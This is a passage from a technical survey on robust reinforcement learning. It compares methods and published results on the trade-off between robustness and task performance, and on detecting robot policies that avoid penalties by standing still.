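Remembering the path raises the worst-case return from 4 to 4.5 without lowering the clean return. Part of the apparent trade-off between robustness and performance can therefore come from limiting the agent to policies without memory. But the number of possible histories grows quickly with the length of a task, and Xu and Mannor warn that finding the best policy with memory may become intractable.

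### From nearly free to very expensive

A robust policy gives up little performance when a safer policy is almost as good as the best one. *First-order Policy Optimization for Robust Markov Decision Process* (Li, Lan and Zhao, 2022) describes an agent that chooses once between going right and going left. Right earns 1 immediately. Left leads down a long corridor to a reward worth slightly more, say 1.01 after discounting. If each of 100 steps along the corridor has a 1% chance of ending in a dead end, going left earns only $1.01 \times 0.99^{100}$, or about 0.37. By going right, the agent gives up about 1% of its return in the original environment but earns 1 instead of 0.37 in the altered one.

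They attribute the fragility to sparse reward. All the reward on the left comes at the end, so one mishap loses all of it. They suspect this also explains some of the brittleness of trained agents in practice.

In *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, Panaganti and Kalathil (2022) prove how badly an agent can do without robustness. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, two returns can differ by at most $1/(1-\gamma)$. They construct a task with only two possible models in which the best policy for the estimated model falls short of the robust policy's worst-case return by at least

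$$\frac{c}{1-\gamma}$$

where $c$ is a positive constant. The loss is thus a fixed fraction of the largest possible loss, however close $\gamma$ is to 1. This is a result about one specially built task, and it does not give the clean return that the robust policy sacrifices.

Panaganti and Kalathil also trained agents to bet on a biased coin until they had $100 or nothing. The coin landed heads 60% of the time under the estimated model. As the researchers lowered this probability in testing, the ordinary policy's success rate fell sharply, and the robust policy did consistently better.

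A gambler who starts this game with $50 and bets $1 at a time is almost certain to succeed with the 60% coin, but has about a one in 640 million chance with the 40% coin. Betting all $50 at once succeeds 60% of the time with the first coin and 40% with the second. If these were the only options, robustness to the 40% coin would lower the chance of success with the 60% coin by about 40 percentage points. But the coin stays the same throughout the game, so a gambler who starts with small bets and switches to large ones after a run of losses could keep much of the advantage of each strategy.

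The possible benefit of robustness also has a limit. For agents that maximise their average reward per step, Yang, Chen and Chi (2026) prove in *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* that the best worst-case average reward is at most $\sigma H_0$ below the best clean average. Here $\sigma$ is the largest share of probability that a model error can move from some next states to others, and $H_0$ is the bias span, which measures how much total reward an agent can gain or lose by starting in one state instead of another.

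At each step, the error can move at most $\sigma$ of the probability from the best next state to the worst, and the values of those states differ by at most $H_0$. The ordinary optimal policy's worst-case average is therefore within $\sigma H_0$ of the best that any policy could guarantee. If the worst mishap sets a robot back by the equivalent of 10 steps of full reward and $\sigma$ is 0.001, robust planning can improve its worst case by at most 0.01 per step. If the mishap sets it back by 1,000 steps, the limit is 1, which is the full reward for a step, so the bound is uninformative. The result assumes that the agent eventually returns to the same set of states wherever it starts, which rules out permanent dead ends like those in the corridor.

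### Could the trade-off disappear?

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, argue that robustness to false observations need not reduce performance. They assume that the best action in the true state is also the best action for every observation the adversary can produce. The ordinary optimal policy then takes the right action whichever observation it receives, so it has the highest return without an attack and the highest worst-case return under attack.

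Li, Zhang and colleagues attribute the fragility of agents trained to find the ordinary optimum to errors in what the agents learn. In deep Q-learning, a neural network estimates the return from each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Training usually reduces the average error in these estimates. They construct a task in which, even when the average error is tiny, almost every state can have a nearby false reading that would harm the agent's performance. If the largest error is small, such readings can exist only near the points where the best action changes. Their method, CAR-DQN, therefore concentrates on the largest errors.

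They tested it on four Atari games, using an attack that could change each pixel by 1/255 of the brightness range. The table compares it with an ordinary agent and with Zhang and colleagues' Kullback–Leibler regulariser. Each cell gives the score without an attack, then the score under attack. Both robust methods used gradient ascent to search for false readings.

| Game | Ordinary agent | Kullback–Leibler regulariser | CAR-DQN |
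|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 / −21 | 21 / 21 | 21 / 21 |
| Freeway | 33.9 / 0 | 33.6 / 23.4 | 34.0 / 33.7 |
| BankHeist | 1,317 / 22 | 1,249 / 966 | 1,307 / 1,243 |
| RoadRunner | 41,492 / 0 | 33,380 / 20,482 | 49,700 / 43,286 |

CAR-DQN lost almost no clean performance (performance without an attack), and on RoadRunner it gained some. The regulariser reduced clean performance on RoadRunner by 20% when it used a gradient search. With computed bounds on the network's output instead, the agent scored 46,372 without an attack and 44,960 under attack, so the loss was not inherent in the penalty.

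The robust agents trained for 4.5 million more steps than the ordinary one, which may explain some of the gain in clean score. In a second experiment, only the measure of error changed. On RoadRunner, an agent trained on the average error scored 43,795 without an attack and 0 under attack, while one trained on the largest errors scored 49,500 and 48,230. Much of the fragility in these games therefore seems to come from how agents learn, and removing it does not require a lower clean score.

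Taken literally, though, the assumption fails for most robots. If small position errors never changed the best action, the best action would have to be the same along the whole track, by the same reasoning that ruled out noise-proof steering earlier. Atari games are different because two screens that require different actions usually differ by much more than one brightness level, so the attack cannot make one look like the other.

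Li, Zhang and colleagues argue that the exceptions are rare. They prove that every exception lies either where the value of an action jumps or within $\epsilon$ of a state where two actions are equally good. With $d$ state variables, they estimate that the volume of this second group shrinks roughly as $\epsilon^d$. This estimate holds if the ties occur at isolated points. But if the best action switches from "left" to "right" across a line, the exceptions fill a strip around the line, and the strip's area shrinks only in proportion to $\epsilon$.

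An agent can also meet these exceptions more often than their volume suggests. A car that keeps to the middle of its lane spends most of its time near the line where the best steering direction changes. But mistakes there usually do little harm, because the two actions are almost equally good. The trade-off may therefore be slight for a robot with small sensor errors, unless many small losses add up over a long episode. The Atari results don't settle this, since the method works only with a fixed list of actions, not continuous motor commands.

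### What entropy bonuses buy

For some robots, the trade-off is visible in how they move. In the *Viability of Future Actions* experiments, agents trained without added noise, with an entropy bonus for unpredictable actions and a penalty for failure. The researchers then tested each agent's most likely action under random disturbances. One task was a pendulum that started upright and failed if it leaned beyond 90 degrees. It earned more reward the closer its lean was to 40 degrees, but its motor was too weak to hold it there. With a larger entropy bonus, the pendulum settled closer to upright, where it earned less reward but withstood more noise.

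A one-legged hopping robot also became more resistant to noise as the bonus grew, but it hopped more slowly. At high bonus weights, training produced some robust robots that hopped forward and others that stood still and collected the reward for staying upright. Standing still is unnecessary if the hopping robots can withstand every disturbance the designer expects. If only the motionless robots can, they are at the cautious end of the frontier between robustness and performance.

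As the weight on the bonus grows without limit, the task reward stops mattering. On a small grid with a cliff between the agent and its target, the most likely path from the left side then leads to the top left corner, away from both the cliff and the target.

In *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025) instead rewarded agents for spreading their time over many states. An agent that stays in one place gets no bonus. Before changing the task, they chose the largest regularisation weights that reduced performance on the original task by less than 5%, so this loss was small by design. Their agents still used some action entropy, which made training more stable.

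| Change to the task | Result with the state-entropy bonus |
|---|---|
| A large wall blocks part of a maze | Clearly better than action entropy alone or no bonus |
| A wall stands between a puck and its goal | More successful than the other methods |
| Small obstacles appear throughout the maze | Better than no bonus, slightly worse than action entropy alone |
| The goal moves to a random place | Better than the other methods, especially when the goal is far from its usual place |

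If a wall blocks one route, an agent that has practised several is more likely to have another that avoids it. Rewarding action entropy tends to add small variations around a single route, which helps with scattered obstacles but not with a blocked path.

Ashlag and colleagues also prove that the state-entropy bonus exactly solves a problem with uncertain rewards, but not one with uncertain transitions. If every state pays the same reward, changing the transitions cannot affect the return, so a regulariser that measured the worst case would have to be zero, and the entropy bonus generally isn't. They also show that for any positive weight and any chosen amount, there is a task where either kind of entropy bonus worsens the average of the worst outcomes by that amount, because the bonus does not favour routes with predictable returns.

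The method also needs enough practice episodes per update to estimate how widely the agent travels. With few episodes, the robustness advantage largely disappeared, while clean performance hardly changed. If the estimate uses a single episode, an agent can get a high bonus by always taking the same long detour, which leaves it with no alternative when something blocks that route.

### Pruning and its three-term bound

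Deleting connections from a trained network, called pruning, can also make a policy less sensitive to false readings. Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, separate its benefit from its cost. Let $\theta$ be the network's original weights, $\theta'$ the weights after pruning and $\Delta\theta$ the difference. For any comparison policy $\bar\pi$, they prove that

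$$J(\bar\pi) - J_{\text{worst}}(\theta') \le \big[J(\bar\pi) - J(\theta)\big] + kG\,\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert + kL_{\theta'}\,\epsilon$$

The left-hand side is how far the pruned policy under attack falls short of the comparison policy without an attack. The first term on the right is the original policy's shortfall without an attack. The second term bounds the return lost by deleting weights, where $G$ measures how strongly the network's output depends on them. The third bounds the damage from observation errors of size $\epsilon$, where $L_{\theta'}$ is an upper bound on the pruned network's sensitivity to its observations. The constant $k$ depends on the rewards, the discount factor and the type of policy.

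Deleting a weight can never increase $L_{\theta'}$, because $L_{\theta'}$ is calculated as the product of the sizes of the network's layers. If pruning removes every weight, $L_{\theta'}$ is zero and the policy is constant. The third term is then zero, but the second may be very large.

The paper's title is stronger than its theorem, which concerns an upper limit on the damage, not the actual damage. Suppose two connections carry the same sensor reading to a motor with weights of 5 and −5, so their effects cancel. If pruning deletes one of them, the upper limit falls, but the motor now responds strongly to every sensor error. The constant $k$ is also about as large as the one in Zhang and colleagues' original bound, so the formula is more useful for explaining why a trade-off arises than for predicting where the balance lies.

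Pedley and colleagues therefore looked for the balance by experiment. They pruned the networks controlling simulated robots during training with Zhang and colleagues' regulariser, using five random seeds, and compared them with unpruned networks trained the same way. For each robot, they found the pruning level with the highest average of clean and attacked performance, which amounts to setting $\beta = 0.5$ after rescaling both scores.

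| Robot | Best share of weights to remove | Effect of removing more |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 30–50% | Clean performance declines |
| Half-Cheetah | 50–70% | Clean performance holds up to about 70% |
| Walker | 30–50% | Robustness collapses beyond 50% |

At these levels, the pruned robots performed 1.1 to 1.6 times as well under attack as the unpruned ones. The gains were larger against attacks designed to change the robot's actions than against those designed to reach low-value states. The gains are probably somewhat exaggerated, because the best level was chosen using the same scores that measure them.

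Pruning sometimes improved clean performance as well as robustness. In those cases, the unpruned policy was below the frontier, so the first gains in robustness didn't reduce clean performance. The same applies to RoadRunner, where the ordinary agent scored lower than CAR-DQN both with and without an attack. These results show that training had missed a better policy, but not how much clean performance an agent would lose by becoming more robust once it reaches the frontier.

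### When standing still is efficient

Adding a safety cost changes which policies count as efficient. If a lower cost is always better, a policy that keeps a robot still and incurs no cost can be efficient however little reward it earns, because every policy that earns more may incur some cost. If the designer instead sets a cost limit, they can compare the policies that stay within it under the expected perturbations by return alone.

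By this standard, the regularised drone that collapsed on Drone-Run was far below the frontier. The drone later trained with SAFER earned far more reward and stayed within the original cost limit under the two main attacks, so the first drone's extra caution achieved nothing the designers had asked for.

The evidence for Ant-Circle is less complete. The safer of the two adversarially trained versions earned far more reward than the collapsed ants, but its average cost under attack was slightly above the limit. Those experiments therefore do not show that an ant could stay within the limit under attack and still earn more than the collapsed ones.

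## How can one tell a robust policy from one that has stopped trying?

An agent that ignores its observations loses no reward when they are wrong, and if it also stands still, it rarely breaks a safety limit. A tester who looks only at how much reward drops when observations are wrong, or only at how often the agent breaks safety limits, will therefore rate it highly.

The table ranks the seven drones that Liu and colleagues trained on Drone-Run by their mean cost over six tests, one without an attack and five with different attacks. The last column gives each drone's largest fall in reward under any attack.

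| Drone | Clean reward | Mean cost | Largest loss of reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulariser, reward-based | 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Adversarial training, reward attack | 226 | 1.7 | 13 |
| Adversarial training, cost attack | 263 | 2.8 | 9 |
| Regulariser, cost-based | 223 | 7.7 | 158 |
| Training with random noise | 343 | 11.9 | 77 |
| Regulariser, action-change | 339 | 32.8 | 74 |
| No protection | 346 | 38.1 | 6 |

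The drone that failed to learn the task ranks first on both measures. The unprotected drone has the second-smallest loss of reward, even though it broke the rules in 79 of 100 steps under the worst attack. None of these five attacks searched directly for the lowest reward. Another attack did, and it reduced the unprotected drone's reward to 265, a loss of 81.

Percentage losses can also mislead. Under one attack, the failed drone's reward fell by 43%, from 0.30 to 0.17, but that percentage means nothing because both rewards are so close to zero. A motionless robot that collects a steady bonus for staying upright would lose 0%.

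### The 30% rule

Liu and colleagues exclude agents whose clean reward is below 30% of the unprotected agent's. On Drone-Run, this sets a threshold of 104, which removes only the failed drone. The drone trained against the reward attack then moves into first place.

They do not explain why they chose 30%, but the choice did not affect their main results. The agents they excluded earned at most 16% of the unprotected agent's reward, and the next-lowest agent earned 44%, so any threshold in between would have excluded the same agents. A threshold of 50% would also have removed one of their own adversarially trained drones on Drone-Circle.

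The rule could easily fail on other tasks. The Solo12 robot described earlier gets about 32% of the maximum reward for following commands if it never moves, so it could pass. The result also depends on the comparison agent. On Car-Circle, a car with a reward of 120 would fail against the PPO-Lagrangian car, which earned 447, but pass against the FOCOPS car, which earned 304.

One could fix the first problem by measuring reward from what a do-nothing policy earns:

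$$\frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_{\text{idle}})}{J(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - J(\pi_{\text{idle}})}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{idle}}$ is the do-nothing policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a competent one. A motionless robot then scores 0, no matter how large a bonus it earns for standing. How low a score counts as failure is still a judgement that depends on what the robot is for.

### When an attack makes a robot safer

Low cost under attack can also mean that the attack was the wrong test. On Car-Run, Liu and colleagues' action-change attack reduced the unprotected car's reward from 561 to 501 and its cost from 0.16 to 0.04, but the same car had a cost of 184 under the cost-raising attack. On Ant-Run, an attack designed to minimise reward reduced the ant's reward from 703 to 498 and its cost from 1.30 to 0.03.

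Liu and colleagues explain that a robot that earns less reward may also stay away from dangerous regions. In the Run tasks, for example, a robot that slows down earns less and is also less likely to exceed its speed limit.

One attempt to improve the action-change attack used it only in states with a high expected future cost. This raised the unprotected car's cost on Car-Circle from 4.9 to 21.9 but lowered the unprotected drone's cost on Drone-Run from 48.3 to 1.8. An attack that targets cost directly can also fail to expose a weakness. The drone trained with random noise had a mean cost of 0.04 under the cost-raising attack and 33.3 under the reward-raising one. A tester therefore needs several attacks and should report the worst result for each robot.

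Some attackers are neural networks trained to make the agent fail. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, found that the training settings that produce the strongest attacker against one agent often produce a weak one against another, so an agent can look robust because nobody found the settings for a strong attacker. They used 2,328 learned attackers per agent, compared with 30 to 200 in most earlier work. These attackers try to lower the agent's return, so testing a robot with a safety limit would also require attackers that try to make it exceed that limit.

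Testing against more attackers can expose a fragile policy, but it won't expose a constant policy, which takes the same action whatever it observes. The same problem can arise in training, because two of the three robustness terms that Andam and colleagues propose penalise the gap between clean and estimated worst-case return, and that gap is zero for an idle agent.

### What to measure

The measurements below would distinguish a robust policy from an inactive one. Those marked as proposals follow from arguments in earlier sections, and Liu and colleagues did not use them on their failed robots.

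| Measurement | What it can reveal | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Reward and cost together, with and without attacks | Low cost that comes with low reward | Published practice |
| Results for every training run | An average that hides failed runs | Proposal; most papers give a mean and a spread |
| Reward and cost at many values of λ | A sudden collapse, or a steady decline in activity | Published for some smoothing methods |
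| A do-nothing policy and the best constant policy | Whether the agent gains anything by observing and acting | Proposal |
| Variation in actions across states | A nearly constant policy | Proposal; smoothing studies report changes from step to step |
| Distance travelled, places visited and episode length | Stillness, pacing or an early crash | Proposal; Fan and colleagues recorded early endings |
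| Size of the regulariser's gradient against the reward's | A regulariser that overpowers the task during training | Proposal |

**Simple policies for comparison.** For a legged robot, doing nothing can mean holding its standing pose. A drone with its motors off falls, so the fair comparison is hovering, even though that requires a responsive policy. The best constant policy can be harder to beat than doing nothing. If the left side is safe 60% of the time in the two-sided task, an agent that earns 0.2 has gained nothing from its sensor, because always moving left earns as much.

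**Variation in actions.** One can measure how much the agent's action depends on what it observes:

$$I = \mathbb{E}_s\Big[D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\bar\pi\big)\Big]$$

Here $\bar\pi$ is the policy's average action distribution over the test states. The score is zero if the agent behaves the same way in all of them. In the two-sided task, an agent that follows its sensor with probability $q$ and otherwise waits scores $q$ bits. With the squared penalty, raising λ from 0.5 to 5 therefore lowers the score from 1 bit to 0.1 bits.

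An idle agent sees little beyond its starting area, so its own recordings can't show how it would respond elsewhere. A better test gives every agent the same states, recorded from a competent agent. An idle agent may respond oddly to states it never encountered in training, so the tester should report results on both the shared states and each agent's own.

**Movement.** A hovering drone's actions can vary a lot while it goes nowhere, which recordings of its position would show. Together with episode length, they would also separate the three possible explanations for the failed drone's low reward and cost on Drone-Run:

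| Behaviour | Length of path | Distance from start | Length of episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hovers in place | Short | Short | Full |
| Drifts back and forth | Long | Short | Full |
| Crashes at the start | Short | Short | Short |

On a circular task, a robot that completes a lap ends where it started, as does one that never moves, so the tester should measure the total angle the robot covers around the centre, subtracting any movement in the wrong direction.

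A policy's average reward can pass the 30% rule even if some training runs fail it. On Ant-Run, the ants with the cost-based regulariser passed, earning 55% of the unprotected ants' reward on average. Liu and colleagues report a mean of 383 and a spread of 257 for these ants. Three ants that earned 590 and two that earned 65 would give almost the same figures, but the two poor ones would have only 9% of the unprotected ants' reward. The reported figures also combine differences between training runs with differences between episodes. Listing the average for each of the five runs would separate the two.

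Researchers often try several values of the penalty weight λ and publish only the best result. The full set of results shows whether raising λ makes the agent better at handling errors or only makes it do less. In the two-sided task with 10% sensor errors and the squared penalty, the agent incurs 0.125 units of cost per unit of reward at every value of λ, so raising λ only makes it do less.

On Drone-Run, adversarial training did more than this. Under the attack that caused the most violations, the unprotected drone incurred 0.23 units of cost per unit of reward, compared with 0.027 for the drone trained against the reward attack. This ratio is useless for agents that earn almost no reward, though, since the failed drone has a ratio of zero. It can also make a robot that is merely slower look better than it is.

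One could check for this by training an unprotected robot with a lower speed limit until its clean reward matches the regularised robot's, then attacking both. If they do about equally well under attack, the regulariser has achieved no more than slowing the robot down would have.

At each update during training, the gradients of the reward and the regulariser may point in different directions. If they are roughly opposite and the regulariser's gradient, multiplied by its coefficient λ, stays larger for a long time, the agent is probably giving up reward to satisfy the regulariser.

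The ratio of the penalty's gradient to the reward's has to be recorded from the start of training, because its final value cannot distinguish an agent trained with λ = 5 from one trained with λ = 1. In the two-sided task with λ = 5 and an initial $q$ of 0.5, the squared penalty's gradient is at first five times as large as the reward's, and the two are equal by the time $q$ has fallen to its best value of 0.1. They are also equal at the end of training with λ = 1, where the agent settles at $q = 0.5$.

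The safety limit can also change the balance between reward and the regulariser. Liu and colleagues' training loss divides the reward and cost terms by $1 + \mu$, where $\mu$ is the penalty weight on excess cost, and then adds the regulariser at a fixed weight. If $\mu$ rises from 0 to 9, the reward term shrinks to a tenth, so the regulariser's weight relative to reward grows tenfold. Liu and colleagues do not report how $\mu$ changed, so it is unclear whether this contributed to the collapses. A record of the gradients would have shown whether it did.

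### Is standing still justified?

A motionless robot may be doing the right thing. A tester can show that it isn't by finding a single policy that earns clearly more reward and still meets the safety limit under the perturbations the designer cares about. Failing to find one is weaker evidence that the robot is right to stay still, because a better search might succeed.

The simplest way to look for a better policy is to retrain with a lower λ and test the result on the original perturbations and limit. In the two-sided task with the linear penalty and 10% sensor errors, the agent waits at λ = 2, but at λ = 0.5 it follows its sensor and earns 0.8 at an average cost of 0.1. If the designer allows that cost, waiting was degenerate. It was also degenerate if the limit is 0.05, because the agent could follow its sensor half the time and earn 0.4. Waiting is the best policy only if the designer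 allows no cost.

Another approach is to train a competent policy without the regulariser and then continue training with the regulariser at full weight. If the robot stays active, the tester can compare the new policy with the original idle policy on the regularised training objective and the safety limit. If the robot becomes idle again, the tester should use the last competent version in that comparison instead.

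| Competent policy | Scores higher than the idle policy on the training objective | Scores lower |
|---|---|---|
| Meets the safety limit under perturbation | The idle robot is stuck at a local optimum | The objective penalises acceptable behaviour, perhaps because λ is too high |
| Breaks the limit | The objective rewards unacceptable behaviour | This policy gives no reason to reject standing still, but another might |

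The tester also needs enough episodes to be confident that the competent policy is acceptable. If a robot breaks no rules in 50 independent episodes, the chance of a violation in the next one could still be nearly 6%, at 95% confidence, which may be far too high for a robot that works near people.

*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that some attacks are so strong that they defeat even an optimal policy that has adapted to them. A tester could check for this by training a specialist policy against a single fixed attack. Withstanding one attack is easier than withstanding every allowed attack, so if repeated attempts to train a specialist all fail, the robot is probably justified in standing still at that attack strength. The tester can then weaken the attack until the task becomes possible.

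To show that the idle robot was too cautious, the tester has to find a single policy that copes with both a working sensor and a reversed one. The specialist's success is not enough. Suppose an attack always reverses the sensor in the two-sided task. A specialist can then earn 1 every time by moving to the side marked unsafe, but it would earn −1 whenever the sensor worked.

### Would current benchmarks notice?

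*RobustRLlib*, the benchmark introduced earlier, compares algorithms mainly by a normalised score:

$$S = 100\,\frac{\bar R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}$$

$\bar R$ is the agent's average score on the task. $R_{\min}$ is usually the score of a random policy, and $R_{\max}$ the score of an expert or a well-trained agent. The formula uses the reward itself, not the reward lost under perturbation, so an agent can't score well just by being steady.

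But a policy that keeps a robot standing still can score higher than a random one. A hopping robot that acts at random falls over almost immediately, while one that stands upright collects a bonus of 1 at every step. The table shows what a robot would score if it stayed in place without falling for a full episode of 1,000 steps.

| Task | Return of a motionless robot | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|
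| Half-Cheetah | about 0 | 2 |
| Walker | about 1,000 | 22 |
| Hopper | about 1,000 | 31 |

A motionless robot would be identifiable from its benchmark score on Half-Cheetah. On Hopper, however, a robot that stood still could outscore a competent one that falls early under a strong disturbance. A reader who saw only the average over several tasks might not realise that a robot had stopped moving.

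*RobustRLlib* reports performance and safety separately for two advanced tasks. In one, a robot arm must open a drawer by more than 30 centimetres while keeping its joints within their limits. Two algorithms both had a success rate of 99.6%, but one stayed within its cost budget in 84% of episodes and the other in none. A motionless arm would probably have perfect safety and no success, so a reader could identify it by comparing the two scores.

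The other task, humanoid walking, is less clear. Performance is the average return over five difficult conditions, while safety is the share of episodes in which the robot stays upright for 20 seconds despite delayed commands. A humanoid that ignored its commands and stood still could have a high safety score, and the benchmark measures performance and safety under different conditions.

Separate success and safety rates can hide how often a policy achieves both, even when the rates come from the same episodes. Suppose a robot completes its task unsafely in half of its episodes and stands still in the other half. Both rates are 50%, but the robot never completes the task safely. Reporting the share of episodes in which a robot completes the task within its safety limits would reveal this.

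*Robust Gymnasium* plots average reward at several disturbance strengths, which would also reveal a Half-Cheetah that doesn't move. *RobustRLlib* compares itself with six other libraries and benchmarks by the number of robust algorithms they evaluate, the kinds of disturbance they cover and how easily users can add tasks, but not by whether they check for inactivity. A do-nothing policy needs no training, so including one on every task in a benchmark would take little more computation than running the tests.

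## Which training objectives protect task performance?

It is better to avoid training an idle robot than to reject one during testing. The regularised objective $J(\pi) - \lambda R(\pi)$ does not limit how much return an agent may give up, so a large enough $\lambda$ can make inaction the best choice. A designer can set that limit by first finding the highest return the task allows, then looking for robustness only among policies that earn nearly as much.

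### Setting a minimum return

Jarne Ornia and colleagues call this lexicographic training, because a dictionary uses the second letter of a word only to order words that share the first. If $J^*$ is the best clean return and $\tau$ is the loss the designer will tolerate, the agent solves

$$\min_\pi R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(\pi) \ge J^* - \tau$$

In the two-sided task from earlier, $J^*$ is 1. With a tolerance of 0.1, the agent follows its sensor 90% of the time under both the squared and the linear penalty. With a fixed weight of 5, it follows the sensor 10% of the time under the squared penalty and never under the linear one.

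Nobody knows $J^*$ in advance, so the algorithm keeps an estimate $\hat J$ and updates it until the return stops improving. Throughout training, it also adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ and a multiplier $\mu$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \nabla_\theta\big[(\beta_1 + \mu\beta_2)\,J(\theta) - \beta_2 R(\theta)\big]$$

$$\mu \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \mu + \beta_3(\hat J - \tau - J(\theta))\big)$$

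The numbers $\beta_1$, $\beta_2$ and $\beta_3$ are learning rates. When the policy earns less than the floor, $\mu$ rises and return gets more weight; when it earns more, $\mu$ falls and robustness gets more weight. The designer therefore chooses a tolerable loss, which is easier to interpret than $\lambda$.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that the method converges if the underlying learning algorithm would converge when trained on the reward alone. If that algorithm finds the best possible return, the resulting policy has the lowest penalty of all policies above the floor. If it finds only a local optimum, the penalty is guaranteed to be lowest only among similar policies. The proof also assumes that every policy keeps revisiting every state, which would not hold for a robot that can fall into a hole and stay there.

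The experiments tested the method on three small grid worlds. In two of them, the agent must reach a target without stepping into lava, and in the third it must avoid moving obstacles. The table gives the reward without noise, then with uniform noise on the observations. Each value is the median of ten training runs.

| Task | Ordinary PPO | Zhang and colleagues' regulariser | Lexicographic, trained on uniform noise | Lexicographic, trained on Gaussian noise |
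|---|---|---|---|---|
| LavaGap | 0.95 / 0.80 | 0.94 / 0.88 | 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.95 / 0.93 |
| LavaCrossing | 0.95 / 0.50 | 0.88 / 0.64 | 0.93 / 0.92 | 0.93 / 0.89 |
| DynamicObstacles | 0.91 / 0.23 | 0.91 / 0.45 | 0.91 / 0.77 | 0.91 / 0.61 |

On LavaCrossing, the lexicographic agent lost almost no reward to noise and gave up only 0.02 of clean reward. The agent in the fourth column had an advantage because it was trained on the same kind of noise used in the test, but the one trained on Gaussian noise also beat the other two methods. However, these tasks are a weak test of protection against inaction, because an idle agent earns nothing and there is no separate safety cost that it could avoid by idling.

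The size of the floor is also slightly unclear. The paper says that the agents should deviate as little as possible from the best return, but gives the tolerance as 0.99 times that return. Taken literally, the update rule would put the floor at 1% of the best return, though the paper presumably meant 99%.

### When the floor is too low

A performance floor set as a percentage of the first solution's return gives little protection if that solution is poor. If training first settles on a policy that keeps the hopper standing still and earns a return of about 1,000 per episode, a 99% floor is 990, which the robot can meet without hopping.

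A designer who already has a competent policy can use its return instead. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) does this for a motion planner. In each scene, it compares the planner's score with that of a reference policy and adds the penalty

$$\big[\max(0,\; J_{\text{ref}} - J(\pi) - \tau)\big]^2$$

The planner incurs no penalty for doing better than the reference or falling slightly short of it. With a tolerance of 2, a shortfall of 5 incurs a penalty of 9. Each scene is compared separately, so a good score in one cannot offset a failure in another. But a penalty protects performance less than a strict minimum would, because a large enough gain in robustness can still outweigh it.

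The floor can also be too high if the robot has a safety limit. When the sensor in the two-sided task is wrong 10% of the time, a cost limit of 0.05 allows the agent to follow the sensor at most half the time, so a floor of 0.9 would be impossible to meet. The designer should base the floor on the best return the robot can achieve within the safety limit, under the perturbations it has to withstand.

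Andam and colleagues instead propose maximising clean return while capping the gap between clean and worst-case return at a fraction of the current policy's clean return. If the fraction is 10%, an agent that earns 100 may lose at most 10 under attack.

This cap can shrink along with the return. Suppose the perturbation in the two-sided task is a sensor that errs 10% of the time, so an agent that follows the sensor with probability $q$ has a gap of $0.2q$. Suppose also that each update meets its cap exactly. At $q = 1$, a cap of 10% of the current return allows a gap of 0.1, so the next policy has $q = 0.5$. This halves the return and the allowed gap, so the following update lowers $q$ to 0.25. With further updates, the agent approaches inaction. A 20% cap would have kept $q$ at 1, and a constant cap of 0.1 would have stopped the decline at $q = 0.5$.

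### Penalising lost value instead of changed actions

Suppose a robot can pass a pillar equally well on either side, and sensor noise makes it go right instead of left. This changes its action completely but not its return, so a penalty on changed actions discourages the switch, whereas a penalty on lost value does not.

The noise disadvantage $D^\pi(s,T)$ is the expected return lost when noise affects a single choice. Jarne Ornia and colleagues square this loss, average it over the states the agent visits and use half the result as the penalty in lexicographic training. They test this penalty with A2C, another standard learning algorithm, which they modify to estimate the value of each action. Each cell gives the reward without noise, with uniform noise and with Gaussian noise.

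| Task | Ordinary A2C | Penalty on changed actions | Penalty on lost value |
|---|---|---|---|
| LavaGap | 0.94 / 0.83 / 0.89 | 0.94 / 0.93 / 0.94 | 0.94 / 0.91 / 0.93 |
| LavaCrossing | 0.91 / 0.66 / 0.78 | 0.91 / 0.78 / 0.83 | 0.92 / 0.76 / 0.87 |
| DynamicObstacles | 0.91 / 0.27 / 0.45 | 0.88 / 0.43 / 0.53 | 0.91 / 0.56 / 0.67 |

The penalty on lost value had a sizeable advantage only on DynamicObstacles, where the spread under uniform noise was 0.27. On the lava tasks, the two penalties performed about equally well. Jarne Ornia and colleagues did not prove that training with the noise disadvantage converges. The penalty is still zero for a constant policy, so it needs the floor too.

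*Regret-based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues, 2023) gives stronger evidence that changes of action are a poor measure. The researchers used a simulated motorway, where an agent earns reward for staying in the fast lane without crashing, and attacked several agents at moments chosen to do the most damage. Only 5% of attacks on an agent trained with RADIAL changed its action, yet its score fell from about 22 to 4.2. One of the researchers' own agents changed its action in 60% of attacks and still scored 20.1. RADIAL had made attacks less likely to change the agent's action, but the few that did were very damaging.

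Their method penalises situations where a mistaken reading would be expensive. If the agent reads $z$ and takes action $a$, the penalty for that step is

$$r(z,a) - \min_{s \in N(z)} r(s,a)$$

where $N(z)$ contains the true states that the reading might represent. A driver can reduce this penalty by leaving more room around other cars, so that a small error in distance does not cause a crash.

An agent that minimises only this penalty can become too cautious, because any action with the same reward in every nearby state has a penalty of zero. Belaire and colleagues acknowledge that this can reduce the clean performance of one version of their method. They therefore train another network to choose between the action with the highest expected return and the one with the lowest penalty. On the motorway, this version scored 24.9 without an attack and 22.7 under a learned attack, compared with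 24.9 and 3.7 for an ordinary agent. On a simulated walking robot, another version had a lower clean return than RADIAL (4,743 against 5,251) and performed about equally well under one of the attacks.

Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, avoid rewarding steadiness at all. They consider an adversary that can alter every motor command slightly. Their agent learns one estimate $Q$ of its return when the motors obey, and another, $Q_{\text{adv}}$, of its return under the worst alterations $\delta$. It then maximises

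$$\omega\, Q(s,a) + (1-\omega) \min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon} Q_{\text{adv}}(s,a+\delta)$$

This resembles Xu and Mannor's weighted sum. Since both terms measure return, an idle robot gains nothing from being steady.

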